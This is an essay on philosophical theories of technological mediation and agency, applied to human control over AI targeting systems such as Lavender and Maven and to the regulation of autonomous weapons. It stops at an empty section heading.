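# How Autonomous Systems Change Human Agency and Control: Philosophical Accounts and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons

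## What do agency, control and autonomy mean here?

Autonomous systems are machines that carry out tasks for some period without a person directing each step. Armed forces use them, and related software, to search for targets, rank them and in some cases attack them. A group of philosophers and social scientists holds that control runs both ways between people and these machines, because the machines also shape what their users notice, how they judge, when they can act and perhaps what they come to call control. Most people picture control as running only from a person to a tool. The dispute matters for law because governments discussing rules for autonomous weapons have to decide what a person must still do when a machine picks or proposes a target.

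A case from the war in Gaza shows the difficulty. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting systems, including Lavender, which marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* quotes one user who said they spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, officers knew that Lavender misidentified people in about one case in ten, and many checked only that the target was a man. But in its reply, which appears in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, the Israeli military states that analysts "must conduct independent examinations"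 to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law.

The officer had control in one sense, because the officer could refuse to sign off. But the officer had not chosen the name and had almost no time to find out why the software had produced it. Senior officials had a wider kind of control, because they had decided how strong the evidence against a person needed to be and how many bystanders a strike could kill. These descriptions are compatible because they rely on different ideas of what control is.

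### Agency and control

Agency here means the capacity to make choices and act on them. On the standard conception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, a being has agency if it can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for reasons. A single event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who switches on a light and so alerts a burglar has done both things but meant to do only the first. Similarly, an officer may approve a strike on a man whom Lavender has wrongly marked as a militant. On this account, the officer has approved an attack on a civilian, though without meaning to.

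The word also has a much broader sense, in which anything that changes something else is an agent. Rain acts on rock in this sense, and software acts on its users. Nobody disputes this, but it implies nothing about responsibility. Some philosophers also attribute intermediate kinds of agency to organisms that lack beliefs and intentions. Anyone who calls a machine an agent therefore needs to specify which kind they mean. Philosophers also disagree about whether individuals always hold agency alone, and on some accounts discussed later, they do not.

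Control is the power to bring about, steer or stop what a system does, in line with one's purposes. Someone can have one of these powers without the others: a Lavender user could stop a particular approval but could not steer the process that filled the list. *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia, 2026) argues more generally that someone can be present in a control process and make a real causal difference to it, yet have no influence over the parts that matter most ethically. It draws on the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who also require knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity for control. If the officers' accounts are accurate, a 20-second approval leaves an officer with little knowledge or opportunity, whatever their formal power to refuse.

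### Two senses of autonomy

"Autonomy" is more confusing than either of these words because philosophers and engineers use it differently. In moral philosophy it means self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomous people as acting on considerations, desires and values that are in some sense their own and don't simply come from outside. Most accounts set competency conditions, which cover capacities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which often concern whether people can reflect on their motives and endorse them. An addicted smoker may meet both kinds of condition in most of life but still lack autonomy with regard to cigarettes.

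Engineers use "autonomy" in a narrower sense, which doesn't require a machine to have motives or reflect on them. In *The age of machine autonomy?*, Bächle sets out a common progression. An automatic device, such as a smoke alarm, reacts to a simple threshold. An automated device follows detailed rules people wrote in advance. An autonomous device extracts patterns from unfamiliar data and adapts to situations its programmers did not work out step by step.

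In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues divide the engineering sense of autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do a good deal unaided, but NASA feared an expensive failure and had a large team of engineers direct them closely. The rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, a mismatch that Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance. The opposite mistake is over-trust, in which people let a machine run freely in a situation that exceeds its abilities, and with weapons this can get the wrong people killed.

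No system has either quality completely. A home thermostat manages by itself indoors but would fail outdoors in an Antarctic winter. Even a Navy SEAL depends on a team, which depends in turn on a larger mission. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that "autonomous system" is strictly a misnomer, since no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation. On self-directedness, they cite a 2012 report in which the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that people supervise all machines to some degree and that there are "no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen, or Marines" either.

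The argument is sound, but it proves less than it may seem to. A missile that needs no help during the minute that matters is autonomous enough to raise every question about control, even if it cannot refuel itself. Bächle takes the misnomer argument further and treats autonomy as a quality of the relations between people and machines rather than a property of either. That is an additional step, because people who depend on food, language and law to decide anything may still be the ones who decide.

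Battaglia uses the concept of "guidance control", from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, to argue against treating an autonomous machine as a candidate for blame, which the shared word can also lead people to do. People have guidance control over an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. Battaglia argues that machines cannot meet these conditions because they cannot recognise another's demand for justification or answer for what they did. Language models do produce justifications on request, so the argument depends on whether producing a justification amounts to standing behind it. Battaglia says it does not, because the machine only simulates the practice of justification.

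### Weapons, decision support and the loop

Weapons policy uses the engineers' sense of "autonomy". Under the Pentagon's definition, last updated in January 2023, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the definition in full. It includes such weapons even when an operator supervises and can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the line between the two depends on who exercises judgement about the target. The phrase "target groups" blurs that line somewhat. If an operator designates a group of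 vehicles and a drone's computer vision then locates them, it is not obvious whether the operator or the drone selected the vehicle that the drone hits.

The Pentagon's definition covers self-directedness but not self-sufficiency, so a crude weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank meets it as well as an accurate one does. A weapon that meets the definition can still be under human control, since somebody chose when and where to activate it. Bächle and Bareis (2025) observe in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that weapons entirely beyond human control remain largely a conceptual possibility. They add that it is often unclear which technologies people mean by "autonomous weapons", a term that can cover anything from drones to computer viruses.

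A decision support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Lavender is one, and so is the US military's Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven's computer-vision models search live drone and satellite footage and put a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects the target, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the attack, all on one screen. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in February 2026.

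That comes to an average of one target every 86 seconds. Because many teams work at once, the average can't be used to tell how long anyone spent on a decision. Observers disagree about what the tempo implies. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that the speed nearly eliminated human deliberation. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that the systems only supplement human judgement, and rejects the idea that officers approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* accepts that officers are supposed to review every target, but warns that they may come to rely on the system too much.

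Military writers often classify the human role by its place in "the loop", the cycle that runs from finding a target to attacking it.

| Position | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Initiates each attack | No attack takes place |
| On the loop | Watches, and can prevent or abort an attack | The attack goes ahead |
| Out of the loop | Often monitors, but the system does not need human control | The attack goes ahead |

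Decision support systems keep a person in the loop. Autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon defines them, put the person on the loop or outside it. US policy permits this. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does.

The loop labels describe a person's place in the decision process but leave out how long that person has, what they can see and whether they understand it. An officer is equally "in the loop" with 20 seconds to decide or two days. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses raised this problem at a congressional hearing in September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions. A single label also hides the division of labour within a mission. The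 Defense Science Board criticised "levels of autonomy" for this reason, because a mission consists of many functions, and people and computers can share each of them differently. A Maven user is in the loop for the order to strike, but the models filter the footage before that user looks at it.

### The instrumental view

One answer to the Lavender question is that people were in control throughout. On the instrumental view, technologies are neutral tools, and their effects come from the purposes of the people who use them. Some expert reactions to the case come close to this view without fully adopting it. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine that the technology was problematic but that its use was a matter of "human decisions". The reporter Brian Merchant located the problem in what AI "lets militaries do" rather than in the AI, but he also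 thinks it gives armies a rationale for more violence.

The view's main attraction is that it makes clear who is accountable. According to the officers, Israeli officials lowered the criteria for killing someone at home and raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept in a strike. The officials had the authority to make those decisions, and an investigator can examine the decisions without any theory of machines. The view also rules out blaming the machine. One Lavender user told Abraham that "the machine did it coldly", and that this made it easier. An instrumentalist would reply that the machine produced a name and that people did everything else. Bradshaw and colleagues think that automation changes its users, but they agree that only people bear responsibility for consequences and decide how much authority to delegate.

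Defenders of the instrumental view can admit that tools greatly change what people can do, as Maven plainly does. But they must maintain that the change traces back to someone's choices, whether the designer's, the commander's or the user's. The view is harder to defend if a tool also changes the judgement and purposes behind its user's choices. Philosophers who deny that technology is passive focus their arguments on this possibility.

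### Three claims about machines and control

Critics of the one-way picture make three different claims, and often run them together.

The causal claim is that working with automated systems changes people's attention, judgement, skill and options. In an example from Bradshaw and colleagues, a household robot changes its owner's job to setting goals and monitoring progress, which takes different skills. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional military analyst who has three minutes to confirm or reject a software rating. The software has given a man called Christo seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force. The analyst doesn't have time to check the machine translations, skips some of the evidence and confirms the rating. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over other evidence or one's own judgement. Because the story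 is invented, it only illustrates the causal claim, and the supporting evidence has to come from experiments on real operators.

The constitutive claim is that, for some actions, the agent is the person and the machine together. CSIS reports that in US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven software matched the performance of an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000 staff. One could say that the 20 people did the work with a far better tool. A defender of the constitutive claim would say that the people and the software did it as a unit, and could cite the Defense Science Board, which described autonomy as a capability that human and machine abilities give the larger system. Both sides accept the comparison with the Iraq War cell, so it cannot settle which description is right.

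According to the conceptual claim, using these systems changes what people mean by control and how much of it they accept as enough. Battaglia notes that nobody used to need to specify "human" control, because there was no other kind. The phrase "meaningful human control" arose only once machines had become possible controllers. This is weak evidence by itself, because guitarists also began to say "acoustic guitar" after electric guitars appeared, and the older instrument did not change. It would be stronger evidence if an army that once required a long review of each target came to regard a 20-second approval as full control.

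The causal claim can be true while the constitutive and conceptual claims are false. Alcohol changes a driver's attention and judgement, but the driver is still the only one driving, and what it means to control a car stays the same. We can judge that a drunk driver lacks control only because that standard hasn't changed. Lavender may be a similar case. If the software's suggestions and the pace of work made officers less careful, each officer may still have been the sole author of each approval, and 20 seconds may be too little time for control in the sense the word already had.

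The conceptual claim could also hold without the others. For example, an army short of analysts might gradually come to accept less thorough oversight, even though every analyst acts alone and judges as well as ever.

The three claims have different practical consequences. If only the causal claim is true, more time, better displays and better training might restore an operator's control. If the constitutive claim is also true, a rule that puts the whole duty on the operator rests on a mistake about who acted. If the conceptual claim is true, a treaty could keep requiring "human control" for decades while its parties came to expect less and less of it. The claims also call for different evidence. Experiments bear on the causal claim, arguments about what can form part of an agent bear on the constitutive claim, and the history of military practice and language bears on the conceptual claim.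 The following sections therefore test them separately.

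## Why do some philosophers deny that technology is passive?

On the instrumental view, tools can make people far more powerful, but the purposes behind an action still belong to people. Three philosophers have attacked this claim about purposes. Bruno Latour, a French philosopher and anthropologist of science, argued that picking up a tool can change what its user wants to do. Don Ihde, an American philosopher, studied how instruments change what people perceive. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher, drew on both to argue that technologies help shape moral decisions. All three deal with technological mediation, in which the technology a person uses shapes how they perceive and act. Their best-known examples include a handgun, a telescope and a hospital scanner, none of which selects anything by itself, so their arguments, if sound, apply to a rifle as well as to an autonomous drone.

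### Latour's gun and gunman

Latour (1994), in *On Technical Mediation*, set out "to give activity back to objects". *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of Latour's 1999 book *Pandora's Hope*, gives a later version of the argument. It starts from two American slogans about gun control. Campaigners say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) answers that people kill people. On the campaigners' view, carrying a gun can turn an angry but law-abiding citizen into a criminal. On the NRA's view, the gun only carries out the will of the person holding it, so a murderer without a gun would have killed anyway, though more slowly. Latour admits to caricaturing both sides, but objects that each decides what the person or the gun is before looking at what happens when the two come together.

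Suppose someone wants revenge but is too weak to take it, so they pick up a gun. If they then do what they had already planned, the gun was only a tool and the NRA is right. If the gun's design leads them to do what guns are for, the campaigners are right. Latour thinks a third outcome is more common, in which the person forms a new goal: they wanted only to injure someone, but with a gun in hand they want to kill. Latour calls this change of goals "translation" and concludes that the shooter is a composite of person and gun, a "citizen-gun". The gun has changed too, from an object in a drawer to a weapon aimed at somebody.

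Calling a gun an agent sounds odd, so Latour prefers "actant", a term for anything, human or not, that plays a part in an action. Actants can be of any size, so an analyst could replace the gunman with a social class or an unconscious motive, and the gun with the gun lobby or with a spring and a firing pin. Latour concludes that the actants must share responsibility for the killing.

Latour calls changing a goal in this way interference, one of his four senses of technical mediation. Another is composition. If a chimpanzee sharpens a stick and uses it to reach a banana, Latour holds that the chimpanzee and the stick reach the banana together. He writes that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies," because flying belongs to a whole association that includes airports, launch pads and ticket counters.

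Latour calls the remaining two senses blackboxing and delegation. Blackboxing hides how much people and artefacts produce jointly. Nobody at a lecture thinks about the overhead projector until it breaks down. When repairers gather round it, what looked like one object turns out to be many parts, each with its own history and makers. A name on Lavender's list hides a similar assembly, which includes the data about the man and the officials who decided how much evidence was enough.

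Delegation moves a task from a person to a thing. For example, a university wants drivers to slow down so that they don't endanger students, and its engineers lay a speed bump. Drivers now slow down to protect their suspension. The bump does a police officer's job at all hours, without the engineers present.

These senses of mediation support different claims. Interference is a plausible version of the causal claim, although Latour supports it with a vignette rather than evidence about people who carry guns. An instrumentalist can easily accept delegation, because it leads back to the engineers and the chancellor who wanted slower traffic. Composition would support the constitutive claim, but it is the weakest of these senses. Flying requires runways, but something can be necessary for an action without being one of its agents, as oxygen is for a shooting. Latour would reply that this objection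 assumes the human is the prime mover, whereas purposeful action and intentionality "are not properties of humans either" and belong to institutions. But someone can accept that an air force acts, as people commonly accept that a bank does, without accepting that its runways act.

### Ihde's four relations

While Latour treats people and things alike, Ihde begins with a person's experience. His approach, postphenomenology, adapts phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. As Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018) explain in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts*, its followers have given up on describing an original world behind our ways of encountering it. They study how particular devices change their users' relations to the world. *Postphenomenological Investigations*, a review of essays in the field in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes four such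 relations as central to Ihde's work.

In an embodiment relation, people perceive or act through a device and hardly notice it, as with glasses. Ihde writes this as (I–technology)→world, grouping the person with the device. In a hermeneutic relation, people read a device to learn about something else. FutureLearn gives the examples of an MRI scan, which represents brain activity, and the beep of a metal detector. The notation becomes I→(technology–world) because the person attends to a representation. In an alterity relation, the person deals with the device itself, such as a robot, and pays less attention to the rest of the world. In a background relation, the device works unattended and shapes the setting, as a thermostat does.

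A drone operator who reads a targeting display can stand in all four relations within a minute.

| Relation | Notation | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (I–technology)→world | Follows a truck through the camera, attending to the road and not the screen |
| Hermeneutic | I→(technology–world) | Reads coordinates, a heat image and a box that marks a possible target |
| Alterity | I→technology(–world) | Responds to a prompt to accept or reject the target |
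| Background | The technology is part of the setting | Relies on the autopilot and data link without thinking about them |

Mediation of this kind amplifies some features of a scene and reduces others. A thermal camera makes a truck's warm engine stand out at night, but it does not capture ordinary colour, so a medical emblem painted on the roof may not show up. If it doesn't, the operator can reason correctly from the image and still miss one of the most important facts about the scene.

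The position of the brackets matters for control. If the picture lags while the operator is steering the camera, they can feel that something is wrong. But if the software has mistaken a bus for a military truck, the box around the bus looks the same as it would around a real truck. The operator can discover the error only in some other way, such as by checking a second sensor or looking at the footage for longer. They may also treat the box as something they have seen, when it is a classification that somebody needs to check. How often operators make this mistake is an empirical question.

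Brey (2000) objects that Ihde records recurring patterns in embodiment without explaining how they arise, and so treats embodiment as a matter of perception when it often involves behaviour too, as in a drone operator's skill with the controls. The relations Ihde describes also depend on context. He calls technologies "multistable", meaning that the same device can have different uses and meanings in different settings. A search-and-rescue team, for example, could use the same thermal display to find people and save them.

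### Verbeek and the ultrasound scan

Verbeek's main example is meant to show that a change in perception can matter ethically. In *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, Verbeek (2008) argues that ultrasound scans give information to the people who make decisions about abortion and also help to constitute them as moral subjects.

According to Arzroomchilar and Novotný's summary of the case, the scan can make a foetus look as large as a newborn baby. The foetus also appears to float freely in space, although it is closely linked to the mother's body. Parents come to see it as a separate individual and, because the scan can detect disease, as a possible patient. The father gains a larger part in the decision, and the mother's womb starts to look like an environment that might threaten the child. Verbeek also writes from experience, and Public Discourse quotes his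 remark that a scan "had reorganized the relations between our unborn child and ourselves".

The scan also changes what the parents have to decide. If it indicates a high chance of Down's syndrome, they must choose whether to continue the pregnancy. In Verbeek's phrase, expecting parents become deciding parents. Even parents who refuse the scan have now made a choice not to know. Ihde made the same point about biomedical technology in general, arguing that people can no longer avoid choosing.

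An instrumentalist can trace many effects of technology to a designer, but the effects of ultrasound are harder to trace this way. Selinger's introduction to *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, a 2012 symposium on Verbeek's book *Moralizing Technology*, describes another of Verbeek's examples, a couch whose velour reveals a hidden pattern as it wears. The designers planned this effect because they wanted owners to grow attached to the couch and keep it. Verbeek points out that nobody developed ultrasound to change abortion practices, so no account of its makers' intentions fully explains the situation parents now face.

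### From influence to hybrid agency

Verbeek concludes that moral agency belongs to combinations of people and technologies, which he calls hybrids. In his argument, he addresses two usual conditions for being a moral agent, intentionality and freedom.

In ethics, intentionality means the ability to form intentions, while in phenomenology it means the directedness of a mind towards something, as when someone sees a tree or fears a storm. Verbeek connects the two meanings, because what people intend to do depends on how the world appears to them. Binoculars and scanners shape how it appears, so on this view they contribute to the resulting intentions, and intentionality is "distributed" over the person and the device.

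Verbeek defines freedom as the ability to relate to what influences us, because nobody in a technological society would be free if freedom required the absence of outside influence. People exercise this ability when, for example, they understand how a scan shapes a pregnancy and decide how to respond. Artefacts have no minds and can't be free by themselves. But people always exercise their freedom in relation to technologies, so Verbeek concludes that freedom, too, belongs to the combination of people and technologies.

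He denies that this makes things moral agents. In his reply to the symposium, he writes that things don't have moral agency, but that humans taken alone don't have it either. He also does not adopt Latour's symmetry between people and things. He wants to keep the distinction between them but rejects the idea that they are radically separate.

### Influence without agency

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, accept nearly everything in Verbeek's account of influence and reject the conclusion about agency. They reconstruct the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

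1. Technologies actively help to shape people's perceptions, actions and existence.
2. People and technologies no longer have a separate existence.
3. Technologies have a kind of intentionality.
4. Therefore moral agency is distributed over people and technologies.

Some critics of Verbeek agree that artefacts affect people, often in ways that nobody can foresee, but deny that artefacts are active. In their view, the active party is the designer or inventor who decides to produce or sell the artefact. They also argue that people and technologies exist separately, since a solar-powered satellite would stay in orbit if humanity died out. If Verbeek means only that technologies influence beliefs and moral judgements, they reply that the Pope does too, and nobody concludes from this that we and the Pope have no separate existence. They add that an artefact can influence what people do without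 having intentions, as an Alpine path does when it encourages walkers to go one way.

Part of this dispute is about the word "active". Peterson and Spahn use it for the party that makes a decision, while Verbeek uses it for anything that contributes an effect of its own, even one that no designer decided on. Both can be right about ultrasound, because the scanner made no decision but still changed parents' situation in a way that nobody had decided on. Peterson and Spahn suggest that the designer is the active party, but this can't always be true in their sense of the word, because some effects of a technology are nobody's decision.

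In the symposium, Peterson further challenges Verbeek's claim that binoculars and thermometers have a share in intentionality because they help to shape new experiences. Peterson replaces the word "technologies" in Verbeek's passage with "mountains" and argues that, by the same reasoning, the Matterhorn should be part of a moral agent, since it shapes the experiences of those who climb it. One could answer that people make artefacts for a purpose, while mountains have no such history. Peterson replies that Verbeek's criterion does not include history, and that intentions do not spread like an infectious disease.

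Verbeek answers that he never attributed intentions to things. He claims that technologies help to shape people's moral intentions by mediating how people are directed at reality. Designers can also change a scanner to improve the choices that parents face, but only if they recognise what it does. That is a good reason to treat scanners differently from mountains in practice, but not to count the scanner as part of an agent, because a thing can influence an agent by shaping their intentions without being part of that agent.

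Another objection is that Verbeek's view gives a single action two agents. Verbeek says that when someone is shot, agency belongs to the gun and the person together, and also that this doesn't reduce human responsibility. Peterson argues that both claims can be true only if the shooter and the shooter-with-gun are separate agents of the same shot. A bank and its chairman may also be separate agents, but we usually hold them responsible for different actions. Verbeek replies that his view is much simpler: people can recognise that technology mediates their actions and still take responsibility for them. This is sensible advice, but an instrumentalist could give it too, and it leaves the person as the only one who can be held responsible for the shot.

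Ibo van de Poel, another contributor to the symposium, objects to inferring the properties of parts from those of the whole. A person can think, but it doesn't follow that their leg can. Similarly, even if a person and a gun together had agency, it wouldn't follow that the gun had any. Verbeek responds that having a share in moral agency does not make things moral agents. Van de Poel also thinks the debate rests on a false choice, because something can matter morally without being an agent. Laws and social structures guide behaviour, and we can judge them good or bad, but nobody calls them agents. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, likewise proposes treating artefacts as moral factors. This keeps what is most valuable in the ultrasound case without attributing agency to artefacts, which critics find incredible.

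Arzroomchilar and Novotný object that Verbeek's account can't distinguish a simple artefact, such as a knife, from an autonomous car that has to respond to traffic its makers never anticipated. Both mediate, so both belong to hybrids in the same way. If they are right, the account also can't distinguish a weapon that selects its own targets from a rifle, which already forms a hybrid with a soldier. A regulator who wants to treat the two weapons differently would need another reason to do so.

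### How neutral is a neutral tool?

The critics still accept that technology can make a moral difference. Peterson and Spahn reject what they call the Strong Neutrality Thesis, which holds that artefacts are never moral agents, never bear responsibility and never affect the moral evaluation of an action. They imagine a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase, intending to kill ten million people. Millions die if the suitcase holds an atomic bomb, but nobody dies if it is empty. Anyone who thinks consequences matter at all should accept that the bomb's presence can affect how we evaluate the action. Peterson and Spahn instead defend the Weak Neutrality Thesis, which holds that artefacts can affect moral evaluation but are never moral agents and never bear responsibility.

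"Neutral" has become a rather misleading name for this position. An artefact can be neutral in Peterson and Spahn's sense even if it changes what people see, want and do, and whether their acts are right. They defend the view that only people decide and only people are responsible.

Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers tried to find a middle position in 2009 by proposing that artefacts matter morally because they change people's "action schemes", the actions open to them and how attractive each one is. The mobile phone, for instance, let people keep in touch with relatives from remote places, which gave them a reason to do it. Targeting software would change an officer's action scheme by putting a strike one click away, even if it did not affect the officer's purposes.

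Peterson and Spahn object that Illies and Meijers end up judging whole situations by options that nobody takes. Suppose engineers invent a safe, clean source of energy that we know nobody will ever use. It seems wrong to say that the invention has made things morally better. They also note that a storm changes a sailor's options as much as a new boat does.

The objection refutes the claim that additional good options always improve a situation, but it doesn't show that unused options are morally irrelevant. When parents decline an ultrasound scan, the option's existence still changes what they have decided. Similarly, an officer who approves a strike without watching the available live footage neglects it, which was impossible before the footage existed.

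### Does mediation still begin with a human being?

Other critics complain that postphenomenology doesn't go far enough. Ritter (2024), in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, notes that postphenomenological diagrams always show people relating to the world through devices, with no arrow running from technology to the human. Ritter traces this to the habit of studying technologies as means that people use. Postphenomenologists say that people and technologies shape each other, but their method starts with a person who already has something to do.

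This complaint is especially strong for automated systems. In I→(technology–world), the dash between technology and world stands for everything that happens before the person looks. For Maven, that includes models filtering footage, and for Lavender, it includes the process that put a man's name on a list. Ritter cites Dmytro Mykhailov and Nicola Liberati, who argue that technologies can interact with other objects without their users being aware of it. Ihde's notation can represent the result of such an interaction but cannot describe the interaction itself.

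The postphenomenologists Robert Rosenberger and Verbeek retain the distinction between subject and object because they want to do justice to the experience of being in a world. Ritter thinks we can study experience without separating people who act from objects that merely function. Karen Barad, Lucy Suchman, Andrew Pickering and N. Katherine Hayles rethink that division more thoroughly.

Verbeek and Ihde reject the instrumentalist idea that a tool leaves its user's perceptions and purposes unchanged, and the ultrasound case gives them good reason to. But they do not fully give up another instrumentalist idea, that a technology is something people use. This is partly an advantage for a theory of control, since the person at the display is the one who will face legal questions. However, their theory explains least about the stages at which no person is looking.

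### What follows for the three claims

The mediation argument gives good support to the causal claim, even for operators who are rested and careful, because a display determines which features of a scene they can see at all. More time may not help them much if they spend it looking at the same display. They may need the original footage or a different sensor. Philosophical examples can't show how large these effects are or how often they lead to the wrong decision.

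The constitutive claim remains unproved. To establish it, Latour or Verbeek would need a test by which the gun is part of the agent but the oxygen, the Matterhorn and a stone that someone picks up to throw are not. Verbeek's conditions don't provide one, and Latour deliberately defines "actant" broadly enough to include them all. No human being acts without some technology, but this shows only that people depend on technology, not that they share authorship of their actions with it.

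The ultrasound case gives some support to the conceptual claim, since parents today answer for decisions that parents a century ago could not have made. But the meaning of "responsible" may have stayed the same, with people answering for whatever they could choose, while the range of choices grew. Targeting software could similarly change how much an officer controls without changing what anyone means by "control".

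## Does agency belong to people, or to people and machines together?

Latour and Verbeek began with a person and a thing, and then struggled to explain why the thing should count as part of the agent. Other writers try to avoid this difficulty by beginning with the relation between the two. Leese and Hoijtink (2019), in *How (not) to talk about technology*, write that "agency does not precede action, but action constitutes agency". On this view, the capacity to act comes from how people and machines work together, so nobody has it fully formed before encountering a machine. Pickering, Barad, Suchman and Hayles all develop versions of this idea, but disagree about what exists before the encounter and how far people differ from machines.

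### Resistance and accommodation

In *The Mangle of Practice*, the sociologist of science Pickering (1993) gives the clearest model of how people and machines can influence each other. The example is the history of the bubble chamber, a device for photographing the paths of subatomic particles. In the early 1950s, physicists had trouble collecting data on "strange" particles, which rarely appeared in the vapour-filled cloud chambers of the time. Donald Glaser, a young physicist at the University of Michigan, reasoned that a denser substance would put more matter in the path of a particle beam and so produce more of the rare events. He tried various liquids and solids, but none showed tracks. In 1952 he succeeded with a small tank of superheated liquid, in which bubbles formed along a particle's path when he released the pressure.

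Pickering calls each failure a resistance, a block on the path to a goal, and each change of approach an accommodation. The cycle continued after Glaser invented the chamber. He wanted to study cosmic rays, which arrive at unpredictable moments, so he wired the chamber to a detector that would trigger it when a ray passed. No tracks appeared, and the other triggers he tried, including the faint sound of the liquid starting to boil, also failed. He concluded that the chamber expanded too slowly to catch the tracks before they vanished. He gave up on cosmic rays and took the chamber to particle accelerators, where particles arrive at known times.

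This changed Glaser's purpose as well as his method. He disliked the "factory environment" of the big accelerators and had hoped his invention would save cosmic-ray physics from them. Even at the accelerators, he tried to keep his work small by using xenon, which is so dense that a small chamber would do. The xenon chamber showed nothing either until his group added ethylene. By then, a project that had started with one graduate student and $2,000 of university money was spending about $50,000 on staff and equipment.

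Pickering names the cycle "the mangle", after the rollers that people once used to squeeze water out of washing. The cycle changed the chamber, Glaser's goals, his working life and the physicists' theory of how bubbles form. Pickering attributes "material agency" to the chamber because tracks appear in it without anyone deciding where they will go, and because Glaser could not know in advance what it would do. But he does not treat people and things as equals, because people imagine a future and try to bring it about, and he sees no reason to think that things such as televisions do the same. Resistances also depend on people's goals. The chamber's slow expansion was an obstacle only to someone who wanted to study cosmic rays with it.

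The case is good evidence that using a tool can change the user's purposes. An army could easily follow a similar cycle. If targeting software produces more names than analysts can check, commanders might hire more analysts, demand stronger evidence or shorten the checks. If they shorten the checks, they might later treat the number of names processed as a goal in itself.

Pickering concludes from Glaser's story that human and material agency are "mutually and emergently productive of one another". But at each step, the apparatus did something unexpected and Glaser decided how to respond. The history shows that Glaser and the chamber changed each other over several years, but not that they jointly made the decision to give up on cosmic rays.

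### Relations that come before the parties

Barad (2003) makes the more radical claim that the parties to a relation get their boundaries and properties from that relation. Barad, a physicist and feminist philosopher, calls this "intra-action" because "interaction" suggests that two things exist first and then affect each other.

The argument draws on the physicist Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics. Measuring a particle's position requires an apparatus with fixed parts, while measuring its momentum requires one with movable parts, so no apparatus can measure both at once. On Barad's reading, Bohr concluded that "position" describes the whole arrangement of particle and apparatus, which Barad calls a phenomenon, and that the particle has no definite position before the measurement. Similarly, light that passes through two slits forms a wave pattern, but the pattern disappears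 if physicists modify the apparatus to detect which slit each photon goes through.

Barad holds that the whole world consists of phenomena like these. Each one contains an "agential cut", which separates an observer from what they observe, and even the line between humans and nonhumans results from such cuts. Agency therefore can't belong to either side. In Barad's words, it "is not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world". Barad also rejects the idea that apparatuses are machines that mediate what Pickering calls a "dialectic of resistance and accommodation". Pickering describes Glaser and the chamber as meeting and changing each other, while Barad thinks they become observer and instrument only through a practice.

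If Barad is right, the constitutive claim follows. Barad's account also fits one feature of targeting software quite well. A man does not have a score of seven out of ten before anyone runs the program, because the score depends on the data, the model and the scale its designers chose. But whether he belongs to an armed group doesn't depend on the program. When officers said that Lavender was wrong about one person in ten, they were comparing its output with facts independent of it. Barad leaves room for objectivity, because a cut separates what people measure from what they measure it with. Barad could add that other practices, such as recruitment, made the man a member or not. That may be true, but those practices took place before the software ran, so the software can still be wrong about him.

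The step from particles to people is also doubtful, although Barad denies that it rests on an analogy and argues that nothing justifies confining Bohr's insight to laboratories. The experimental evidence comes from measurements of quantum systems, while an officer arrives at work with training, memories and a rank that don't depend on the display. Finally, the theory applies to every action in the same way, so, like Verbeek's, it gives us no way to distinguish a soldier with a rifle from a soldier who launches a weapon that picks its own targets.

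### How one arrangement differs from another

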